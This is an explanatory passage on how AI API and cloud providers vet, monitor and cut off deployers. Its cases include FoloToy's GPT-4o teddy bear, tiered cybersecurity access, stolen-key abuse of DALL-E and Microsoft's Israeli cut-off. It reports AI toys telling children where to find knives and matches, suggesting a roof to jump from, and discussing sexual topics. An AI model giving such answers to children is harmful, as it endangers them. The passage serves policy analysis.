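An identifier doesn't tell the provider a user's age, which was the most important fact about FoloToy's users. In November 2025 the US Public Interest Research Group Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. PIRG's researchers had talked with four AI toys. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* lists them as FoloToy's Kumma bear, Miko 3, Robot MINI and Curio's Grok, which has the same name as xAI's chatbot.

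FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics*. The bear told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. It also explained how to light the matches.

The sexual conversations took more prompting. When the researchers brought up "kink", the bear described it in detail and asked about the user's own preferences, according to AFP. It went on to more graphic subjects in conversations that lasted up to an hour. The researchers accepted that a child was unlikely to use that word or ask the follow-up questions an adult would, but they were surprised by how readily the bear kept introducing new explicit ideas. The answers about household dangers are probably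 the more serious finding, because a small child could easily ask a toy where the matches are.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after the report came out, according to the December news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension happened by 14 November, when PIRG published OpenAI's confirmation of it, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). (OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), published on 20 November, puts the suspension "earlier this week", which is a few days too late.) FoloToy had stopped selling the bear by 19 November.

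Kumma was on sale again by December. AFP found that FoloToy's website now listed Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, as the toy's supplier. Press reports from late November also said that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. If so, the suspension lasted about two weeks, and FoloToy may have used both suppliers. When PIRG retested the bear, it no longer gave the earlier answers about matches and kink.

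So the product improved, at least on the questions that had caused the scandal. The suspension may have caused this by forcing FoloToy to change models or by giving it a reason to add its own filters. But FoloToy had also just received very bad publicity shortly before Christmas, and might have fixed the bear even if OpenAI had done nothing. It also knew exactly which questions PIRG had asked, so a better test would put new questions to the old bear, the new bear and each bear's underlying model without the toy's instructions. Differences between a bear and its underlying model would show the effect of what FoloToy had added, and differences between the two models would show the effect of changing supplier.

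The case shows that an API provider can cut off a deployer within about a day of receiving evidence. It can't show how often OpenAI does so, because newspapers are unlikely to hear about a suspension unless a consumer group publicises it.

OpenAI told Fox Business that its rules on protecting minors apply to every API developer, and that "we monitor and enforce them". But it seems to have needed PIRG to find this violation. One likely reason is that a question about where to find matches is ordinary when an adult asks it, so OpenAI would have to know that the question came through a teddy bear to recognize the problem.

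A provider could often identify children's toys built on its model by searching deployers' system prompts for mentions of toys and children, then asking those deployers what they are selling. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that gives the model its character, and deployers normally send it through the provider's servers with their requests. A toymaker could avoid attention by leaving out any mention of children, but then its toy might well not speak in a way that suits children.

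### Who may build a talking toy

PIRG next tested what providers ask developers before giving them access. Its report *Not for Kids. Found in Toys* came out in March 2026, four months after the suspension. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, and required only basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers planned to use its models and whether the product was for minors. The testers then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

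This test covers how providers admit developers but provides little evidence about how they monitor them. A trial chatbot that nobody sells sends few requests, and a provider might have noticed a real toy later. The result is still awkward for OpenAI, which had just suspended a toymaker for endangering children but was still admitting developers without asking whether they made toys.

Anthropic's question is worth asking even though a dishonest developer can lie, because many toymakers would answer truthfully, and Anthropic could then require test results before the toy goes on sale. A false answer would also give Anthropic a simple reason to close the account. In a statement published with Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, R.J. Cross, who oversaw PIRG's research, said that many of the problems "could have been easily spotted" if the toy companies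 had looked more diligently. If she is right, an honest toymaker could easily produce the test results.

PIRG also found more than two dozen toys that sellers advertised as running on leading AI models, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. The advertising doesn't prove that the toys use those models, because a seller might use the name ChatGPT to attract buyers, or keep using it after changing suppliers. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* nevertheless treats it as proof.

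Not every such toy would break a rule. NBC News reports that AI companies restrict children's use of their own chatbots but often place no similar restriction on developers who build products for children. OpenAI said it suspended FoloToy for violating its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, so it objected to what the bear said. Providers can usually enforce such a rule only after a toy has broken it.

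Other toys had similar faults after the suspension. In January, Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reported that a tester posing as a child had asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from. The toy suggested "Your roof or a window" and told the user to be safe. Another toy, Bondu, told a tester where to find dangerous objects and chemicals at home. It advised asking a grown-up before touching things like sharp kitchen tools but didn't treat the question as a possible sign of self-harm. The same month, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates products for families, advised against AI toys for children aged five and under.

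These tests don't identify which company's model gave each answer, so they can't show which API provider should have acted. They do support Cross's remark to CNN that removing one toy was "a good step but far from a systemic fix".

### One model, two levels of access

A toymaker and a bank can use the same general model, but some abilities are too dangerous to offer to everyone who can pay. Providers therefore use tiered access, in which customers must prove more about themselves to get fewer restrictions.

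On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, at the same price. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while Mythos is for approved customers in those fields.

When a Fable user asks about hacking or biology, the safeguards may pass the question to an older, less capable model. *Claude Fable 5.2* specifies Opus 4.8 for flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 for biology in most of Anthropic's applications. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic also keeps Fable requests for 30 days by default to check them for misuse.

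Fable's safeguards probably take little away from most users. On a test of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to the safeguards. Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores for its cybersecurity tests, so the published scores don't show how much hacking ability the safeguards remove. Because the two products share a model, a Fable user who found a reliable way past the safeguards would in effect have Mythos.

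Anthropic has widened access to its Mythos models in stages. In April 2026 it gave the first of them to a small group of organisations, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) recounts. It later added about 150 more organisations, and now security specialists can apply through a standing scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

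- **Defense Access** is for work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Up to 75 people per organisation can use it. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
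- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

Anthropic also requires more evidence for higher tiers. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic can check much of this with third parties. It relies more on trust for security controls, such as staff background checks, because applicants only have to attest that they have them.

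The higher tiers probably favour large and established companies. A talented newcomer could struggle to meet the requirements, although Defense Access remains open to them and includes Mythos. Applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days.

Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems unless Anthropic grants a separate permission. A security firm can apply to use Claude for clients if its staff review everything before the client sees it. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product if its customers cannot direct the model or see its raw answers. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions. By preventing outside customers from instructing the model directly, these limits largely avoid the problem of one API key serving thousands of unknown users.

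OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two main tiers, which CyberScoop described in August 2026. Blue suits most people who defend computer systems, and Red is for more advanced testing. The table compares the two companies' rules, using OpenAI's current Daybreak instructions.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Open to individuals | Defense Access | Blue |
| Organisations only | Red Team Access and Specialized Access | Red |
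| What approval changes | Looser safeguards on its general models and Mythos | Fewer refusals on general models; Red adds models trained for security work |
| Extra approval | For any service or product sold to customers | For GPT-6 Cyber, the newest security model |
| Use by outside customers | Some services and restricted products | Forbidden, apart from a separate partner programme |

OpenAI decides whether to reduce refusals based on both the customer's approval and the model. A customer approved only for Blue gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but needs Red to get them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Approved customers still have to turn the setting on. This limits accidents, since an employee writing a marketing email doesn't need a model willing to write an attack.

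Both schemes are much stricter than the ordinary sign-up that PIRG tested. The companies' instructions describe how vetting should work but don't give the number of applicants approved, rejected or later removed, so readers can't tell from them whether the vetting keeps out skilled criminals, who might set up a plausible security firm and wait a year.

### Ways around a ban

A banned developer can try to open another account under a false name. If the provider asks only for an email address and a card, this takes a few minutes and a second card. It is harder where OpenAI requires an ID, because OpenAI limits each person to one organisation, so the developer has to borrow, buy or forge someone else's identity.

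Abusers can avoid registration by using stolen API keys. Their requests look to the provider like those of the honest deployer that owns the key, so the provider warns the deployer instead. Anthropic requires customers with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will not accept long-lived keys.

Resellers buy access in their own name and pass it on to others. A reseller can look like one busy deployer, so the provider may have vetted the reseller but not the people using the model. OpenAI forbids reselling Daybreak access or relaying requests for outsiders. Anthropic can remove customers from its cybersecurity scheme if they serve clients without approval. To enforce these rules, a provider has to notice that one account's traffic comes from many unrelated people, which is difficult if the reseller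 sends false identifiers or none. But once the provider finds a reseller, it can cut off all of that reseller's users at once.

A developer can change suppliers without deceiving anyone. FoloToy replaced its chatbot within weeks, and another toymaker could do the same with a less careful supplier, since many models can hold a conversation for a teddy bear. A security firm that lost access to Mythos would have fewer alternatives, at least until competitors caught up, so it would probably take the threat of suspension more seriously than a toymaker would.

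## Case reports: cloud providers that cut off customers

A toymaker that loses its API access can rent a server from a cloud provider and run an open-weight model there. The cloud provider will know much less than the API provider did about what the toy tells children. But the three largest cloud providers, Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google, also run models for their customers. When they do, they are API providers too, and their software can check every request.

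### What the provider can see

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes three ways to use a model from Azure's catalogue. Customers can install it on rented machines they manage, send requests to a copy Microsoft runs, or download it and run it elsewhere. The table shows what a cloud provider can usually see and stop in each case.

| Service | What the provider sees | What it can switch off |
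|---|---|---|
| Rented machines | Who pays, which machines run and for how long, how much data the customer stores and moves | Machines, storage or the account |
| A model the provider runs | All of the above, plus requests and answers | A request, the model or the account |
| A model on the customer's own servers | The download | Later downloads |

The photo-app developers in the earlier example run their model on rented machines. Their bill for an hour of removing backgrounds would look much the same as their bill for an hour of digitally undressing people, because both tasks keep a graphics processor busy and send pictures back to users.

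Some services fall in between. For example, customers can run their own versions of Amazon's Nova models on SageMaker. AWS scans the inputs and outputs for abuse, but no employee can read them, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

Customers who rent machines can also hide their data from the provider. As Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring*, all three companies offer encryption and "confidential computing", which protects data even while a program is using it. If a customer turns on both, the provider can't read the data, even if its terms allow it to.

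### Abuse monitoring on the three clouds

According to Microsoft, monitoring on Azure starts with classifiers that rate the severity of harmful requests and answers. Other software looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around the safeguards. An AI model then checks a sample of the suspicious traffic, and an employee may review it if the model's result is too uncertain. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

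The rules on storage and human review differ by cloud and by model. The table draws on Microsoft's instructions for Foundry, its service for running AI models; *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which cover Bedrock, the AWS equivalent; and Google Cloud's instructions from November 2026.

| Service and model | What the provider may store | Who can avoid review by staff |
|---|---|---|
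| Foundry, models sold by Azure | Suspicious samples that need human review | Customers whom Microsoft approves |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing, apart from suspected child abuse images | Everyone, with the same exception |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Suspicious traffic, for up to 30 days | Everyone, because the review is automated |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Customers eligible for a special Anthropic programme |
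| Google, most of its own models | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Requests and answers, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | Customers with a master agreement |
| Google, Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Customers whom the model's maker approves |

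Large organisations have the best chance of avoiding human review. Under Microsoft's access rules, only Foundry customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for an exemption. Automated checks may continue, and if they find signs of severe abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to turn human review back on. Microsoft acknowledges that detection may be less accurate without human review. Google exempts customers that have signed a master agreement instead of accepting its standard online terms. In August, Google Cloud also offered other customers a form to request an exemption, but the November instructions no longer include it.

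The model's maker can also set the terms. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now reviews this content itself instead of sharing it. Google still tells customers they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

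Anthropic wants this traffic stored because an attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless by itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves sometimes use a company's stolen login details, and that this is hard to spot without a record of normal use. But many banks and other regulated businesses found it difficult to use models with this requirement. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the 30-day rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026).

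In response, Anthropic began introducing a system this autumn that lets eligible customers keep the records in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan the records and send any warnings to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read them. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without the 30-day storage. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026.

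Sending the warning to the customer should work well when a thief is using a bank's account, because the bank will want to know. It's a poor check when the customer is the abuser. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and it can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse, according to its *Covered Models*. A large company is also easier to identify and sue than an anonymous nudify developer. But some large customers are intelligence agencies, which can do far more damage than a small app.

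### Microsoft and the Israeli Ministry of Defense

Microsoft sells the Israeli Ministry of Defense software, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. After employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported that they had found no evidence in this first review that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

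On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) traces the project to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the *Guardian* report, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants.

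The reviewers used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, and did not open the ministry's files. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained that the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

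On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and its other businesses there, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

The Israeli intelligence unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT* reproduces extracts from the *Guardian*'s September report, which found that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the final destination isn't publicly confirmed. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for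 Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse* cites Israeli officials who told *The Times of Israel* that the unit had backed up everything before it lost access.

The loss of storage therefore probably did little to stop the surveillance. Losing the AI services may have disrupted the unit more, since it would have had to rebuild whatever depended on them, but nobody has published evidence of how long that took. The *Guardian*'s first article had in effect warned the unit, much as Civitai's announcement warned the archivists. To keep the data in place, Microsoft would have had to freeze it almost as soon as the article appeared, withholding a customer's files over an unproven allegation.

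The cut-off may also have done unintended harm. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that the cut-off was complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The evidence against him includes six recordings, and he has asked the court to halt the process of authenticating them.

Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026. Its factual findings had not changed, according to *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). It promised closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. It also promised stronger checks before signing national-security contracts, according to *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (The National, 2026). The stronger checks seem more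 useful, because Microsoft can ask an intelligence agency what it wants to store and why before a contract starts, and refuse the work if the answer is unsatisfactory, without accessing any private data.

EFF and four other rights groups asked Microsoft in May to publish its findings. The company then released *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* points out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data. The public still has to rely on the *Guardian*'s sources for what the recordings contained and how the military used them.

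Lawfare describes Microsoft's action as a private "kill switch" on a state's surveillance programme. Many people will welcome its use in this case, but Microsoft could enforce its own terms in the same way against a government programme that courts and voters support.

### Stolen access to an image generator

In July 2024, Microsoft found that a group was using API keys stolen from Azure customers to make forbidden images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The group also sold this access to others, and its users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft revoked the group's access and, in December 2024, sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia.

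The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. A host normally has no power to investigate beyond its own machines, but the seized site gave Microsoft evidence about the people behind the scheme. In February 2025 the company named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and announced that it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Cancelling the stolen keys alone would have achieved less, because the group could have stolen others.

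The difference between the two cases is consistent with how much Microsoft could see of each customer's activity. Microsoft ran the image generator, so it could find forbidden images by examining traffic on its own servers. In the Israeli case it mainly supplied storage, and its first review found no violation. It acted only after journalists told it which unit to look at and what that unit was storing. These are only two cases, both involving Microsoft. Cloud providers don't publicise most suspensions, so cases that start with a newspaper article are probably overrepresented among known cases.

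Microsoft also acted selectively in both cases. It cut off particular subscriptions and stolen keys, whereas Amazon's removal of Parler took a whole social network offline. A selective cut-off spares harmless uses but puts less pressure on the customer. Its effect depends on how easily the customer can replace what it loses. Phone recordings can be stored on any cloud with enough space, but a proprietary model is harder to replace. The image-generator group could have switched to an open-weight model, but its customers would have lost the ready-made service they were paying for.

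### The objection to closer monitoring

Microsoft might have found the recordings earlier if it had searched the ministry's files. But it would then also have needed the right to search the files of hospitals, newspapers and political campaigns that use Azure. Lu argues that if the US government required cloud providers to look inside their customers' data, the requirement could violate the Constitution in two ways.

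The first problem is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can usually search its own systems, but a court may treat it as the government's agent if it has no independent reason for the search. Customers who encrypt their files can reasonably expect privacy even though the files are stored on someone else's computer. American courts give weaker protection to information that people give to a business. Lu thinks this weaker protection may apply to records of computer use, but not to encrypted content. Customers might also give up some protection by accepting a provider's terms, depending on how clear and specific those terms are.

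The second problem is the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak. Lu argues that computer code can be expression, so forcing a provider to write a tool that decrypts its customers' data would be compelled speech.

Lu's main example is a rule that the US Commerce Department drafted in January 2024. It would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The draft let the Secretary of Commerce decide how to judge a model's capabilities. A provider might have had to examine the model or its training data to comply. By contrast, Lu thinks the government could probably require reports of objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long.

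These constitutional arguments are weaker against a provider that monitors customers for its own reasons, as all three clouds do when they run models, but the privacy concern remains. A lawyer's client may not care whether a government or a company made it possible for a stranger to read their file. A tool that lets safety staff decrypt everything would also be useful to spies and thieves.

For some purposes, a provider doesn't need to see the content. It can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use and the time in seconds. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

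*10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations*

This is about three times the European Union AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The provider would have to estimate the 40%, but even if the true share were half that, the total would still be above the threshold. The provider could identify a run of this size from its own records without seeing any training data. In its draft, the Commerce Department also asked for customers' names, addresses and payment details, which providers mostly collect anyway.

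Records and identity checks can also help with smaller customers when a rule depends on who the customer is, as Microsoft's ban on police facial recognition does. In its second Israeli review, Microsoft found enough evidence in bills and emails to justify a cut-off, although the *Guardian*'s sources had told the company where to look.

Neither method would catch the photo app, because its developers could give their real names, pay on time and rent a single graphics card, as thousands of honest small businesses do. Reading its users' photographs would reveal the abuse, but it would also invade the privacy of users who only wanted a new background. A cloud provider that receives a complaint could instead install the app and test whether it can undress an AI-generated picture, as researchers did when they audited face-swap apps.

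## How platform control and the law affect each other

Since 2 December 2026, the photo app's developers have risked a fine if they offer it in the European Union without adequate safeguards against users undressing people in photos. Before then, whether they could sell it there depended mostly on their hosts' own rules.

Other laws impose duties on the hosts themselves. Governments also write to hosts asking for stricter moderation, use them to control other companies, and sometimes demand that they relax their rules.

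### The EU ban on undressing tools

The EU banned AI nudification apps by amending the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's first proposal to amend the Act did not include the ban, but several governments and groups in the European Parliament asked for one (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The abuse of Grok early in 2026 drew more attention to the subject than any small nudify app had (Köver, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, 2026). Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). The member states agreed later that month, and the EU published the final text on 24 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

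The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or showing the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The only defence is that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

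A developer can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system, such as a nudify app, that is intended to make such material. The other is to offer a system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and makes the material as "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the developer sees or hears about.

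The photo app falls under the second test. If it undresses people whenever a user asks in plain words, the outcome is clearly reproducible, and the developers need a filter or a model that refuses. In Gorwa and Veale's terms, the law judges a tool by its potential use but lets the developer avoid liability by adding safeguards. This seems a better rule than banning every model that repaints images well.

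The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards in the text's introductory paragraphs, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. They consider measures adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A box that users tick to confirm consent would probably fail that test. Alexandersson objects in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026) that a tool can hardly verify whether the person in a picture agreed. For most photo-editing tools, the practical answer is to refuse all requests for such material.

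The ban deliberately leaves out clothes try-on apps that reveal no intimate parts, new backgrounds for pictures that are already nude, and realistic pictures of partly dressed adults whose intimate parts stay covered. Many of the Grok images that made the ban popular showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a tool that makes only those would remain legal under it. Bouchaud and Semenzin welcomed the ban as a step forward but noted criticism that its wording is too narrow to cover every kind of harm.

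### Who has to obey it

The AI Act calls the photo app's developers "providers" because they offer the finished system. A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

That exclusion matters for people who make fake nudes at home. Alexandersson reads the ban as covering them, and Stanciuc writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But the amendment prohibits such use only by "the deployer", so a teenager with a private copy may well be outside it. Alexandersson expects national criminal law to deal with most such cases anyway.

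The ban is harder to apply to open weights. The Act exempts much open-source software, but not banned systems. The ban covers AI "systems", though, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system once somebody adds other parts, such as an interface. Alexandersson writes that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers sharing weights alone, but then states without qualification that uploading weights fine-tuned to undress people is illegal. That reading fits the ban's purpose, but the wording leaves room for doubt. The Commission could settle the question in its guidelines, which are in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

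The original developer of an open-weight model has some protection. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, had warned that holding such developers liable for every possible misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, someone who removes a model's safeguards is now responsible for the altered version as a new system. This rule may be hard to apply, because the legal test is whether abuse requires "significant technical modification", and removing a filter can take as little as deleting a few lines of code. If regulators decide that such a change is not significant, a filter supplied alongside the weights won't be enough, and the developer will need to build safeguards into the model itself.

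### The first day

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model they run on, with some exceptions, and the Commission handles AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

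The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum at whichever is lower. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would therefore risk at most

*0.07 × €2,000,000 = €140,000*

That is less than one month's revenue, and the authorities have to find the business first. The fine is a much stronger threat to a company like xAI than to the small developers who specialise in this abuse.

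*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. When the investigators uploaded an AI-generated photograph to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free.

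A test on the first day can't show whether the ban will work, because regulators hadn't had time to act. The test picture also didn't show a real person, so the sites could claim that they would have refused a picture of someone real who hadn't consented. But their main precaution seems to be asking users to confirm consent, which gives little reason to believe that claim. Mantzarlis suggests a legal safe harbour for testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose.

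The sites still depend on hosts and other suppliers, including mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic. At least two send pictures to a model that they label as Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that the Act applies to foreign providers too, but an anonymous operator abroad can ignore a fine. Losing its servers or its place in search results would be harder to ignore.

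### Notices and deadlines

A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), governs what hosts must do about other people's illegal content. It applies to any service that stores information for its customers, including model hubs, app stores and cloud providers.

Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can send a host an electronic notice saying where illegal content is and why it is illegal. If a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination, the notice counts as giving the host knowledge of the content. A host that knows and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability. A host that removes content must normally give the uploader its reasons. Online platforms, except small ones, must also offer an internal appeal and cooperate with outside dispute bodies, which probably explains why Hugging Face's policy mentions one.

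The DSA defines illegal content broadly enough to include the offer of an illegal product. The new ban therefore affects hubs even though it doesn't name them. In November, a Space that digitally undressed people broke Hugging Face's policy, and the company could handle a complaint much as it liked. If the same Space now breaks the AI Act, a well-supported notice about it has legal consequences for the hub.

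Governments may not use the DSA to impose a general duty to monitor everything users upload. This protects privacy, but it means the law relies on complaints, which were the weak point of moderation on Hugging Face. Someone has to find the Space, test it and report it. A notice that includes the original picture and the undressed result would be more useful than a bare accusation, and would work much like the "evidence packs" Gorwa and Veale proposed.

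Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the "systemic" risks their services create, such as violence against women, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to stop nudify apps from spreading. It also asked the app stores how they prevent users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request is an early step in supervision and doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation.

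Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, argue that the EU's rules act too late and put the strongest duties on the wrong companies, because most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, shown in or associated with sexual deepfakes. "Associated" is a broad term here, since the searches found live manipulated images of only eight members. Another 22 had pages that paired their biography or portrait with a link to a nudify tool. Those pages still show how easily a search for a politician can lead to a tool for making sexual deepfakes of her.

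The EU also sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours. The American deadline comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also made publishing NCII a federal crime. Since May 2026, the act has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

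This helps a victim who has found a picture, but the Act doesn't require anyone to remove the tool that made it. Britain has gone further by criminalising the making and supply of such tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on enforcing these offences.

### One tool under three laws

Suppose the photo app's developers publish their clothing feature as a free Space on a model hub and also sell it through an app store. Neither version has a filter, and both will undress people in photos on request. The table shows each party's most likely duties, although regulators and courts have not yet tested several of them.

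| | EU ban | Digital Services Act | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | Add adequate safeguards or withdraw the tool | No hosting duties; a right to reasons if a host removes it | Must not publish such images themselves |
| The hub | Probably not the provider of someone else's Space | Handle notices, give reasons and, unless it is small, hear appeals | Remove reported images that users have posted on its pages |
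| The app store | Probably not the provider of someone else's app | The hub's duties, plus risk assessment if it is very large | Seldom relevant, because users' images are elsewhere |

A researcher uploads an AI-generated portrait to the Space, gets a nude picture back and sends both to the hub. The hub can ask the developers for a filter or take the Space down, and it must tell them why. If it does nothing, it risks liability from then on. It has no duty under these laws to warn the app store, so the same tool can stay on sale there until someone notifies the store too.

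If someone uses an AI tool to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude and posts it on a social network, the classmate can, in the United States, demand that the network remove it within 48 hours. Because the demand goes to the social network, the model hub and the app store may never learn of it. A victim who also wants the tool stopped must first find out which tool was used.

The hub's legal position is less certain if it supplies the computers that run the Space. The developers still look like the provider, because they chose the model and wrote the program. But the European Parliament and Council expect more from providers that keep "effective control" over a system, for example through a web interface, and a hub has much of that control in practice. If regulators treated the hub as a joint provider, it would have a strong reason to start running the automatic tests that AI Forensics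 has shown are possible.

### Contracts that move legal duties

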